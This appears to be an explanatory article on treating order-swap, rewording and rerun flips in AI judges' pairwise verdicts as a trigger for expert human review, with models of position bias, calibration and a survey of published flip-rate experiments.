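# Flipped verdicts from a single AI judge as a trigger for human review

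## What it means for an AI judge to contradict itself

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output or picks the better of two outputs. Its verdict can change even when the outputs stay the same. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 judges two answers to a user's question about business etiquette in Japan. One answer comes from GPT-3.5 and the other from Vicuna-13B, an open model, and each makes seven points. GPT-4 reads the GPT-3.5 answer first and prefers it because it covers dress code and language. After the researchers swap the order of the answers, GPT-4 prefers the Vicuna answer because it covers titles, eye contact and communication styles.

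Each reason is true of the answer it supports, so the contradiction is hard to spot from either verdict alone. The study's default instructions also tell the judge not to let the order of the answers influence it. Newer models still contradict themselves when the order changes. For the four judges in *CodeHOI* (2026), reversing the order changed the preference on 11.7 to 20.0% of pairs.

A change of this kind is called a flip. Detecting one takes a second call to the judge and no human time, so flips are tempting to use as a review trigger, a rule that selects items for a human expert to check. Whether they make a good trigger depends on what they correlate with.

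### Why most verdicts go unchecked

One of the two main jobs of AI judges is comparing models. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, distinguish judges that see a single answer from judges that see several at once. A judge usually scores a single answer. Given two, it makes a pairwise comparison, naming the better answer or, if the instructions allow, declaring a tie. Developers turn many such verdicts into rankings and public leaderboards.

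The judge's other job is to label training data. Chatbot developers have long paid people to choose between pairs of answers, and trained models towards the kind of answer people chose. An AI judge can make the choice instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of this kind of training, describes the change as replacing the human's probability of preferring an answer with the AI's. Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current use of the method, in training a Japanese model family. A judge scored several candidate answers to each prompt, mostly for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developers trained the model to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. A wrong verdict at that step trains the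 model to favour a worse answer.

People can check only a small fraction of this. Zheng and colleagues paid their human graders, mostly graduate students, $20 for 20 questions. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of GPT-6 as a judge at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, and notes that this must be paid again for every new version of the model under test. Professional work takes even longer for people to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on tasks from real occupations, one comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, so a thousand would take roughly half a working year.

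### Three ways to ask again

Position bias is the tendency to favour whichever answer stands in a particular place. An order swap repeats the comparison with the two answers in each other's positions. It also swaps their labels, and the effects of position and label can differ. Zheng and colleagues found that one early judge, Claude-v1, tended to favour the name "Assistant A" as well as the first position.

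A rewording changes the wording of the judge's instructions but keeps their meaning. For example, "Which response is better?" might become "Name the stronger of these two answers." *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested judges this way, using a second set of instructions that differed from the original in framing and structure. It is easy to change the meaning as well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) includes a stricter rubric among its changes, and a judge that gives a different verdict under a stricter rubric may simply be following it.

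A rerun sends the same request again. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so a second run can reach a different verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran each comparison ten times with an identical request and found that some verdicts changed.

Swapping the answers or rewording the prompt also means running the judge a second time, so a flip in either test may come from the rerun alone. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the judge compares two answers for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. One answer is just 5050, and the other gives the formula and then 5050. With the bare answer first, the judge picks it in one run for being concise, but in another run picks the formula for its detail. With the order exchanged, it picks the bare answer both times. Anyone who ran each order only once would see either a flip or a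 stable preference, depending on which run they got.

### Counting a flip

After an order swap, the raw verdicts mislead. A judge that replies "the first answer" both times has picked two different answers, and a judge whose reply moves from "first" to "second" has stuck with the same one. So each verdict has to go back to the identity of the answer before anyone compares the two. Call the answers A and B, whatever their position on the page:

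| Verdict with A shown first | Verdict with B shown first | Answers preferred | Flip? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Second | A, then A | No |
| Second | First | B, then B | No |
| First | First | A, then B | Yes |
| Second | Second | B, then A | Yes |
| Tie | Tie | Neither | No |
| First | Tie | A, then neither | Depends on the study |

The last row causes confusion. Shi and colleagues count a win that turns into a tie as inconsistent. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) records only a choice of A or B, so a win can't turn into a tie. Flip rates from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable.

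Probabilities need the same conversion. Suppose the judge gives the first answer a 0.7 chance of being better when A is first and a 0.6 chance when B is first. The chance that A is better is then 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other. Ba and colleagues make this conversion so that every number refers to the same event, "A wins". Rewordings and reruns don't change the order of the answers, so they need no conversion.

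The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict changes. For $N$ items, let $v_i$ be the judge's original verdict on item $i$ and $v_i'$ the verdict after the change, both expressed as answer identities:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[v_i \neq v_i'].$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the verdicts differ and 0 when they match. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls the same quantity the conflict rate. In one of its results, the verdicts conflicted on 37 of 80 questions, a rate of 46.3%. When the judge grades single answers, $v_i$ is a grade, and any change of grade counts as a difference.

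Yagubyan defines "flip rate" differently, as the share of repeated runs on one item that depart from the most common verdict. If 43 of 50 runs favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%. But two fresh runs on that item would disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), which is what the formula above measures.

### What to do with a flipped verdict

There are four options: call it a tie, drop the item, average the two verdicts, or send it to a person.

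Zheng and colleagues had the judge see every pair of answers in both orders for MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. They call this the conservative approach. Their alternative is to assign positions at random, which evens out the bias over many comparisons but doesn't show which verdicts depended on position. The conservative rule stops position from deciding a winner, but it records a tie both when the judge twice declares the answers equal and when it twice picks whichever comes first.

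Dropping the item makes the record cleaner but smaller. Zheng and colleagues also report agreement between GPT-4 and human graders this way, leaving out ties and conflicting verdicts. On the first part of the questions, agreement rises from 66% to 85%, while the number of votes falls from 1,343 to 859. Some of the rise is arithmetic, because removing ties also raises the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), an audit of judges for image editing, describes the two-order rule as a filter that removes unstable pairs without resolving them. It also gives a more lenient version, which keeps the winner when the judge picks an answer in one order and declares a tie in the other.

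Averaging uses both verdicts. Lee and colleagues average the judge's probabilities over the two orders before training on them, and Wang and colleagues average scores. In the example above, 0.7 and 0.4 average to 0.55, a slight preference for A. But 0.95 and 0.15 also average to 0.55, as do two verdicts of 0.55. Someone who sees only the average can't tell whether the judge slightly preferred A both times or switched answers when the order changed.

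None of these three adds new information about the answers. A human reviewer does, but has to be paid. In an early example of this approach, Wang and colleagues sent people the 20% of their questions on which the judge's repeated verdicts were most mixed. Such a rule is worth having only if experts' time is better spent on flipped items than on others.

### Two separate questions

Testing whether flipped verdicts are wrong more often than consistent ones requires a reference label, the verdict that a study treats as correct. Sometimes anyone can check that label. Zheng and colleagues show a comparison of two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. One answer gives 19, which is right, and the other gives 20. The reference label is therefore the answer with 19, and GPT-4's verdict for the other answer is an error.

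When a judge flips between two answers, it has picked each of them once, so if the reference label names a winner, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. Shaik and colleagues note that the accuracies in the two orders must therefore add up to 100% on flipped pairs. This follows without any experiment, but experiments can show how often the judge is wrong when it does not flip.

Experts may themselves disagree on that item. The etiquette question has no answer key, so its reference label has to come from people, often by majority vote, and is less certain than an answer key. Wang and colleagues had three annotators judge 80 comparisons, and on average each annotator matched the majority only 71.7% of the time, even though their own vote counted towards it. In *GDPval*, experts agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons and with an automated grader on 66%. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement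 in HealthBench* (2026), which analyses doctors' grading of medical chatbot answers, reports an overall disagreement rate of 22.5%.

The kind of human review a flipped verdict calls for depends on whether experts would agree about the item. If flips occur mostly on items where the judge is wrong and experts would agree, one expert can correct the verdict. If they occur mostly on items where experts disagree, one expert's ruling only adds another opinion, and it might make more sense to ask several people or record the item as contested. Flips could occur on both kinds of item, and a study with only one label per item can't be used to distinguish them.

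AUROC, one of two measures that recur in tests of review triggers, is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong verdict as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose an order swap flips three of four wrong verdicts and two of six right ones. There are 24 possible pairs of a wrong verdict and a right one. In 12 of them only the wrong verdict flipped, and in 2 only the right one did. In the other 10, both or neither flipped, so each counts as half. The AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71.

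Coverage is the share of items on which the judge's verdict stands without review. If all five flipped items go to an expert, coverage is 50%. One of the five accepted verdicts is wrong, an error rate of 20%. Picking five items for review at random would leave an error rate of 40% on average. The remaining mistake is a stable error, as far as the swap can show, because the judge gave the same wrong verdict in both orders, so the trigger did not flag it for review.

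## What a flipped verdict can reveal in theory

A small model of the judge shows which wrong verdicts a swap exposes and which it misses. Let $d$ be the judge's perceived gap, meaning how much better it finds answer A than answer B, and let $b$ be its position bias, the extra pull of whichever answer comes first. Both are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, 1 means about 73% for A, and 3 about 95%. The bias helps A when A comes first and hurts it when A comes second:

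$$\text{A first: } \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = d + b, \qquad \text{A second: } \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = d - b.$$

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this equation to study 21 AI judges, with a separate bias for each. The equation goes back to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver on comparisons in which order matters.

Suppose the judge always gives its likelier verdict, so that it picks A whenever the log-odds are above zero. Then it flips exactly when $d+b$ and $d-b$ have opposite signs, which happens when the perceived gap is smaller than the bias. With $b = 1$:

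| Perceived gap | Chance of picking A when A is first | Chance of picking A when A is second | Verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | A, then B (flip) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | A, then A |
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | B, then B |

Suppose experts prefer A on all three items. The judge is right in both orders at a gap of 2 and wrong in both at −2. Swapping the order doesn't expose the mistake at −2, because the bias is too weak to reverse the judge's preference, so the swap can't distinguish these two items. A flip means that the perceived gap is small relative to the bias, whatever the gap's sign. Flips can therefore find mistakes only to the extent that the judge makes them on pairs it finds close.

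When the bias is large, a verdict can flip even if the judge doesn't see the two answers as close. With $b = 4$, a judge with a perceived gap of 2 picks A with probability 0.998 in one order and 0.12 in the other. The verdict flips, and the two probabilities average to 0.56, which looks like a near-tie. Averaging the log-odds instead cancels the bias and recovers the gap of 2, or an 88% preference for A. Cai and colleagues also distinguish averaging over the orders from removing the bias. Anyone who can read the judge's probabilities can therefore work out its preference on some flipped pairs without paying a reviewer, though people may not share that preference.

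The size of the perceived gap also depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is how strongly it responds to a real difference in quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the quality gap by each judge's sensitivity and then adds a term for position bias. A judge with sensitivity 1 and bias 1 flips on the same pairs as a judge with sensitivity 3 and bias 3, but the second judge is much better at telling good answers from bad ones. A high flip rate is thus weak evidence that a judge can't recognise quality. When Liu and colleagues ranked chatbots from judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, including the position term changed the top chatbot from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, in line with human votes.

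The model gives each judge one fixed bias, which is a simplification. A real judge's bias may vary from pair to pair, so a flip could result from an unusually strong bias on that pair rather than a small perceived gap. A single swap can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### One of the two verdicts is right

A contradiction can prove a mistake even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) build a general test on this fact in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives different answers to two inputs that must have the same true answer, at least one of its answers is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. A model that passes the test may still be wrong. Fluri et al. tried the test on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, and found positions where rotating or mirroring the board changed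 its estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%.

Swapping the order of the answers gives a more exact result. If ties are not allowed and the verdict flips, exactly one of the two verdicts is right. The judge's accuracy on flipped pairs, averaged over both orders, is therefore 50%, however accurate it is on other pairs.

A judge's accuracy on flipped pairs averages 50% across the two orders, but in a single order it can be higher or lower. Suppose a judge favours the answer shown first, and the better answer happens to come first in 70% of the pairs on which it flips. The judge is then right on 70% of those pairs as first shown and on 30% after the swap. Assigning positions at random brings the expected accuracy back to 50%. The average need not be 50% if the judge can declare ties, because if A is better, a judge that moves from B to a tie is wrong both times.

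A flipped verdict is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, and the value of reviewing it depends on how often the judge is right on unflipped items. If the judge is right on 90% of those, a flipped verdict is five times as likely to be wrong as an unflipped one. At 60% it is only 1.25 times as likely, and below 50% the trigger sends experts to the items where the judge is less likely to be wrong.

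That last case can happen. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead judges. It was right on 46.3% of pairs and flipped on 32%. If its accuracy was about the same in both orders, the 50% identity implies that it was right on about 45% of the pairs where it did not flip. Someone who reviewed only the flipped pairs would then have checked the slightly more accurate part of its output.

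### How many errors the swap catches

Let $f$ be the flip rate and $a$ the judge's accuracy on unflipped pairs. Half of the flipped verdicts are wrong, which makes $f/2$ of all items. Among the unflipped ones, $(1-f)(1-a)$ of all items are wrong. If every flipped item goes to an expert, the share of errors that reaches one is

$$\text{share caught} = \frac{f/2}{f/2 + (1-f)(1-a)}.$$

Compare an unsteady judge and a steady one on 1,000 comparisons each:

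| | Unsteady judge | Steady judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip rate | 30% | 2% |
| Accuracy on unflipped pairs | 90% | 93% |
| Items sent to experts | 300 | 20 |
| Errors among those items | 150 | 10 |
| Errors nobody reviews | 70 | 69 |
| Share of errors caught | 68% | 13% |

An expert who reviews the steady judge's flips still finds one mistake for every two items, compared with about one in 13 under random review. But there are only 20 such items, so the trigger helps this judge little. If the experts are always right, its errors fall from 79 to 69, and the swap doesn't show which of its other verdicts are wrong. Both systems end up with about 70 errors, but the steady judge is better because it needs 280 fewer reviews.

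In the gap-plus-bias model, this happens because reducing the bias narrows the range of perceived gaps that produce a flip but doesn't correct the mistaken gaps. If a developer trains all the position bias out of the unsteady judge, the 300 pairs that used to flip get the same verdict in both orders. If 65% of those verdicts are right, the judge makes 175 errors on its own instead of 220. But the swap flags none of those 175 errors, whereas reviewing the old version's flips left only 70 errors.

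More accurate judges tend to flip less. Across eight judges on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and flip rate. Some of the correlation is arithmetic, since every flipped pair pulls a judge's accuracy towards 50%.

Research on question answering suggests that repeated mistakes persist as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers per question from Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Mistakes that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while mistakes that a model repeated every time stayed level or rose slightly. A detector that looks for variation between samples had an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B's varying mistakes on science questions, but 0.46 on its repeated ones, which is slightly worse than guessing.

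In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) report a similar problem with newer models. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and a financial calculation dataset, along with variants that reordered the options, paraphrased the question or added irrelevant text. About 90% of items passed their consistency threshold. Accepting only those items would have cut the error rate by roughly a third, but they included 60% of all the wrong answers. Requiring perfect consistency lowered the share of items that passed and were wrong only from 5.2% to 5.05%.

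These questions often have more than two possible answers, so the 50% identity does not apply, and the inconsistent answers were wrong about a third of the time. Reviewing the inconsistent tenth of answers would have caught 40% of the errors, a share between those for the two imaginary judges above. Neither study had models compare pairs of answers, so the figures suggest the general pattern but can't be used as a judge's $f$ and $a$, which must be estimated from a labelled sample of that judge's own verdicts.

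### Close pairs and distant pairs

The formula counts every error as equally bad. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that for ranking they are not. They start from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Each text $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance that it beats text $j$ depends only on the gap $\Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$:

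$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

This is the earlier model without position bias, except that $\Delta$ is the gap between the texts' true strengths and $d$ was the gap as the judge perceives it. The log-likelihood of a verdict is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Reversing the verdict changes that number by exactly the size of the gap:

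$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

At a gap of 0.1, the expected verdict is only 1.1 times as probable as its opposite, and a judge that sampled its verdicts using the true strengths would pick the weaker text 47% of the time. At a gap of 3, the expected verdict is 20 times as probable. Brocai and Becker conclude that flips on close pairs are expected noise, which averages out over many comparisons, whereas a flip on a distant pair is strong evidence of error. The gap-plus-bias model helps explain such an error, because a judge that always gives its likelier verdict can flip on a distant pair only if its position bias is large or it misjudges the gap as small.

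Brocai and Becker illustrate the consequence for rankings with simulated judges that all agree with simulated humans on exactly 60% of pairs and differ only in which pairs they disagree on. As more of the disagreements fall on distant pairs, the judges' rankings match the true one less closely, even though pairwise agreement stays the same. The simulation can't establish whether real judges behave this way, which Brocai and Becker also try to measure using texts that people have rated.

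Review usually aims instead to get individual labels right. Averaging over other comparisons can't correct a wrong label, and a simple count of wrong labels weights mistakes on close and distant pairs equally. Half of the flipped verdicts are wrong in either group, so by that count there is no reason to prefer distant pairs.

An expert's correction of a flipped verdict is more useful when the gap between the pair's scores is large. Suppose that experts' own choices follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities. On a pair with a gap of 0.1, two experts agree 50.1% of the time ($0.525^2 + 0.475^2$), so replacing a flipped verdict with one expert's choice hardly improves its chance of matching the next expert's. With a gap of 3, two experts agree 91% of the time, so the same review raises that chance from 50% to 91%.

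When a question has an answer key, a right answer and a wrong one are never close for a reviewer, even if a judge can't easily tell them apart. In the earlier integer-counting example, the answers 19 and 20 may look alike to a judge, but anyone who checks will choose 19. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs become scarce where there is an objective standard and the candidates are well separated. But they point out that close pairs matter more when a leaderboard has to distinguish models of nearly equal strength.

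Close pairs may also matter more when the labels are used for training. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed 30% of the preference labels used to train reward models, which learn from such labels to score answers. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins between the answers nearly destroyed the training signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left most of it intact. This is a harsher test than a flipping judge would provide, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group and a flipped verdict is wrong only half the time. The result is still a good reason not to assume that mistakes on close pairs matter as little in training data as they do in rankings.

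In practice, nobody knows the true gap between two texts at the moment of review. If the judge has compared the same texts many times, a ranking fitted to all its verdicts can estimate the gap, and a flip between texts that are far apart in that ranking deserves attention. But preference data for training often has just a few answers to each prompt, which leaves little data for fitting a ranking. A flip then shows that the judge is uncertain about an item, but not whether experts would find it easy.

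### Running the same request twice

So far the judge has always given its likelier verdict. Now let it sample, picking A with probability $p$ each time. Two independent runs differ if they give A then B, with probability $p(1-p)$, or B then A, with the same probability. The chance of a flip on a rerun is therefore

$$2p(1-p).$$

If a judge picks one of two verdicts with probability $p$, the chance that two runs disagree peaks at 50% when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 18% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, give the general formula for any number of possible verdicts, which is one minus the sum of their squared probabilities. A judge that picks A half the time, B 30% of the time and a tie otherwise will give a different verdict on 62% of reruns.

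Sampling also makes the result of a swap less reliable. In the table with $b = 1$, the items with perceived gaps of 2 and −2 never flipped. If the judge samples, each has a 29% chance of getting different verdicts in the two orders. So a swap will sometimes flag the wrongly judged item by chance, but no more often than the correctly judged one.

If a judge is calibrated, the rate at which its verdicts flip on a rerun exactly matches its error rate. Calibrated means that its probabilities match how often it is right, so when it gives A a 70% chance, A is the better answer in 70% of such cases. If it gives A probability $p$, a sampled verdict is wrong with probability $p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$, which is also the probability that two runs disagree. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, for models trained repeatedly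 with different random seeds. In their experiments on image classifiers, the rate at which two such models disagreed was close to their error rate.

The disagreement rate can be far from the error rate when a model is poorly calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the disagreement rate is the error rate implied by the model's own probabilities. In one of their examples, the true label is A 70% of the time, but the model gives A a probability of 20%. Two samples from the model differ 32% of the time, yet a sample is wrong 62% of the time. Checking whether a model is calibrated on new data requires labels, which the method was meant to avoid. Kirsch and Gal also found that calibration got worse on the inputs where models disagreed most, which are the ones a review trigger would select.

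A bias present in every run is a clear case of bad calibration. Suppose a judge slightly prefers B, with a perceived gap of −0.5, but has a position bias of 3 and always sees A first. It picks A 92% of the time, and two runs agree 86% of the time. More runs only estimate the 92% more precisely, and a majority vote settles on A. Swapping the answers would lower the chance of A to 3% and reveal the bias. If the judge instead favors long answers without good reason, that preference is part of $d$ and stays the same in both orders, so swapping wouldn't reveal it either.

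When Yang and colleagues sampled Qwen3 judges several times on LLMBar, the correlation between errors in different samples ranged from 0.944 to 0.972. For the smallest judge, taking the majority of five votes instead of a single vote raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Developers can also make reruns agree by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Feng and colleagues describe the effect on a judge whose log-odds are $+a$ under one wording of the instructions and $-a$ under another. At temperature $T$, these become $+a/T$ and $-a/T$. With $a = 0.5$ and $T = 1$, reruns with the same wording differ 47% of the time, and the two wordings give opposite verdicts 53% of the time. At $T = 0.1$, reruns differ only about 1% of the time, but the verdict depends almost entirely on the wording, and the two wordings give opposite verdicts 99% of the time.

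The order of the answers can also decide a verdict. Shaik and colleagues removed sampling from four judges by having them always choose the most probable next word. No verdict changed when they repeated 100 comparisons with the answers in the same order, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

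## Experiments that swap the order of the answers

Wang and colleagues tested the order swap in 2023 on 80 questions, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges. Their prompt told the judge to make sure that the order of the answers did not affect its judgment. Each judge compared answers from Vicuna-13B with answers from ChatGPT, a model of similar quality, and with answers from the much weaker Alpaca-13B. The order mattered anyway:

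| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's wins when shown first | Vicuna's wins when shown second | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 41 | 19 | 37 (46.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca | 74 | 74 | 4 (5.0%) |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2 | 66 | 66 (82.5%) |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca | 30 | 72 | 42 (52.5%) |

Both judges' verdicts flipped less often when the two models were unequal in quality. Similarly, GPT-4's verdicts often flipped when its scores for the two answers were within a point of each other, and were fairly stable when the scores were at least three points apart.

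The win counts also show which position gained from the flips. When ChatGPT judged Vicuna against Alpaca, Vicuna won 42 more times when its answer came second than when it came first. Since 42 verdicts changed, every flip favoured the second answer. When ChatGPT judged Vicuna against its own answers, at least 64 of the 66 flips favoured the second answer. GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer, though less consistently, with at least 22 of its 37 flips on the Vicuna-ChatGPT pairs going that way. Its four flips on the Vicuna-Alpaca pairs left Vicuna's win total unchanged.

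### Three measures of 15 judges

A flip rate alone doesn't show whether the order caused the flips or which position the judge favoured. Shi and colleagues therefore measured 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families in three ways. They used MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software development tasks, and compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

Repetition stability is the share of runs that give the most common verdict when the same request is sent three times, averaged over all requests. A request with two verdicts for A and one for B scores 0.67. Position consistency is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, which is one minus the flip rate.

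Preference fairness measures direction. Suppose that in $n$ comparisons the judge flips towards the later answer $L$ times and towards the earlier answer $E$ times. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of all flips, subtract one from the other, and rescale the result. It is 1 if every comparison flips towards the later answer and −1 if every comparison flips towards the earlier one. The weights cancel, which leaves a simple formula:

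$$\text{preference fairness} = \frac{1}{n}\left(L\cdot\frac{L}{L+E} - E\cdot\frac{E}{L+E}\right) = \frac{L-E}{n}.$$

A score of 0 means that the flips balance, not that there are few of them. Position consistency gives the total number of flips, so the two scores together give the number in each direction:

| Judge and test | Position consistency | Preference fairness | Flips towards the later answer, per 100 pairs | Flips towards the earlier answer, per 100 pairs |
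| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench | 0.82 | 0.02 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4, DevBench | 0.83 | −0.13 | 2 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MT-Bench | 0.82 | 0.01 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DevBench | 0.76 | 0.22 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, DevBench | 0.23 | 0.75 | 76 | 1 |

In the first row, GPT-4's flips on MT-Bench favour the first and second answers almost equally, while in the last row Claude 3 Haiku picked the later answer almost regardless of content. The direction of the bias varies between judges in these results, and the same judge can lean differently on different tasks, although Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer.

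### Quality gap and length

Shi and colleagues found that flips depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on length. They tested the length of the question, of the answers and of the whole prompt. None of these helped predict how often a judge flipped, though answer length helped slightly to predict which position it favoured.

Part of the link with quality comes from how they measured quality. They had no outside rating of the answers, so they defined the quality gap as the distance between 50% and a model's win rate according to the judge. They also counted every flip as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If 40% of a model's comparisons flip, it can win at most the other 60%. Since a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is at most 80% and its quality gap at most 30 points, however good its answers are. Wang and colleagues' score gaps have a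 similar weakness, because they come from the judge under test.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by setting the quality gap between answers in advance. Their test, SAGE, has six answers to each of 650 questions. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. Scores from a separate model confirmed that the hard answers were closer in quality, and people took 10.4 minutes per comparison on the hard version, compared with 7.3 on the easy one. The judges were roughly three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a quarter of the hard pairs.

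The study by Feng and colleagues is better evidence that close answers cause flips, although it still doesn't use people's ratings of the answers, which Brocai and Becker's does. Human reviewers may also be inconsistent on such pairs. When Feng and colleagues applied the same measure to human graders, inconsistency reached 33.2% on complex tasks.

### Flip rates in newer judges

On a sample of 1,120 SAGE pairs, the flip rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. All three are small or inexpensive models. They could declare a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counted as a flip.

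Stronger judges flip much less. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and measured flip rates for 17 of them. The average was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs whose labels depend on correctness instead of taste. The averages hide a wide range:

| Judge | Flip rate on MT-Bench | Flip rate on JudgeBench | Agreement with JudgeBench's labels |
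| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% | 64.5% |

Most judges flipped more on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but the two most accurate ones flipped less. A likely reason is that a judge that can work out the correct answer to a JudgeBench problem will find one answer clearly better, whereas some MT-Bench pairs are close for any judge. A judge that can't work it out has little basis for choosing, so the order can decide the verdict. How hard a pair is therefore depends partly on the judge, and a flip by GPT-4o-mini on a maths problem doesn't indicate that an expert would find the problem hard.

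Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might flip at different rates when they can reason at length.

### Why a swap needs a control

Swapping the answers also means running the judge again, and a verdict can flip on a rerun even when the order stays the same. To measure the effect of the order, researchers also have to repeat the identical request and compare how often the verdict flips with and without the swap.

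*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* uses identical repeats as a control. Five judges compared 616 pairs of edited images, each pair made from the same picture and instruction. When the order stayed the same, the judges reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of their verdicts. The least stable judge, qwen3.5-plus, reversed 10.5% on repeats and 60.9% after a swap, so the order accounts for roughly 50 points of its flip rate. A sixth judge, tested separately as a replication, reversed 1.2% on repeats and 45.5% after a swap.

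The control can also show that the order matters little. Shi and colleagues' repetition stability can be converted into a flip rate for reruns. With three runs and two possible verdicts, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the amount by which stability falls short of 1. GPT-4's stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench therefore means that about 6% of its verdicts change on a rerun, compared with 18% after a swap. For OpenAI's o1-mini, which had a stability of 0.90, the figures are 20% and 24%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. That holds for GPT-4, but swapping the order adds only about four percentage points to o1-mini's flip rate.

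They ran the judges at a temperature of 1, which makes reruns vary more. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and sent each request three to five times. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on about 0.5% of reruns and 18.9% of swaps, so nearly all its flips come from the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict on about 3% of reruns and 4.1% of swaps. Most of the pairs that a swap would flag for this judge may be ones where its verdict already varies between reruns, so a second round of testing could flag a partly different set.

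Feng and colleagues report inconsistency rates of 25% to 76%, without a control for the judge's randomness. They note that their main measure combines this randomness with position bias, so the rates are an upper estimate of the effect of answer order.

### Correcting the judge or reviewing the item

Even when the order does cause a flip, the reason may be the judge or the particular pair. A judge that leans towards one position on everything produces flips in one direction, as Claude 3 Haiku did on DevBench. Measuring and removing that single bias makes more sense than paying experts to review 77 of every 100 pairs.

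*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with much the same form as the gap-plus-bias equation, and proves that showing a pair in both orders separates the judge's preference from its bias. The bias is half the difference between the log-odds for A when A comes first and when it comes second. With only one order, a judge that favours A for its quality looks the same as one that favours A for coming first.

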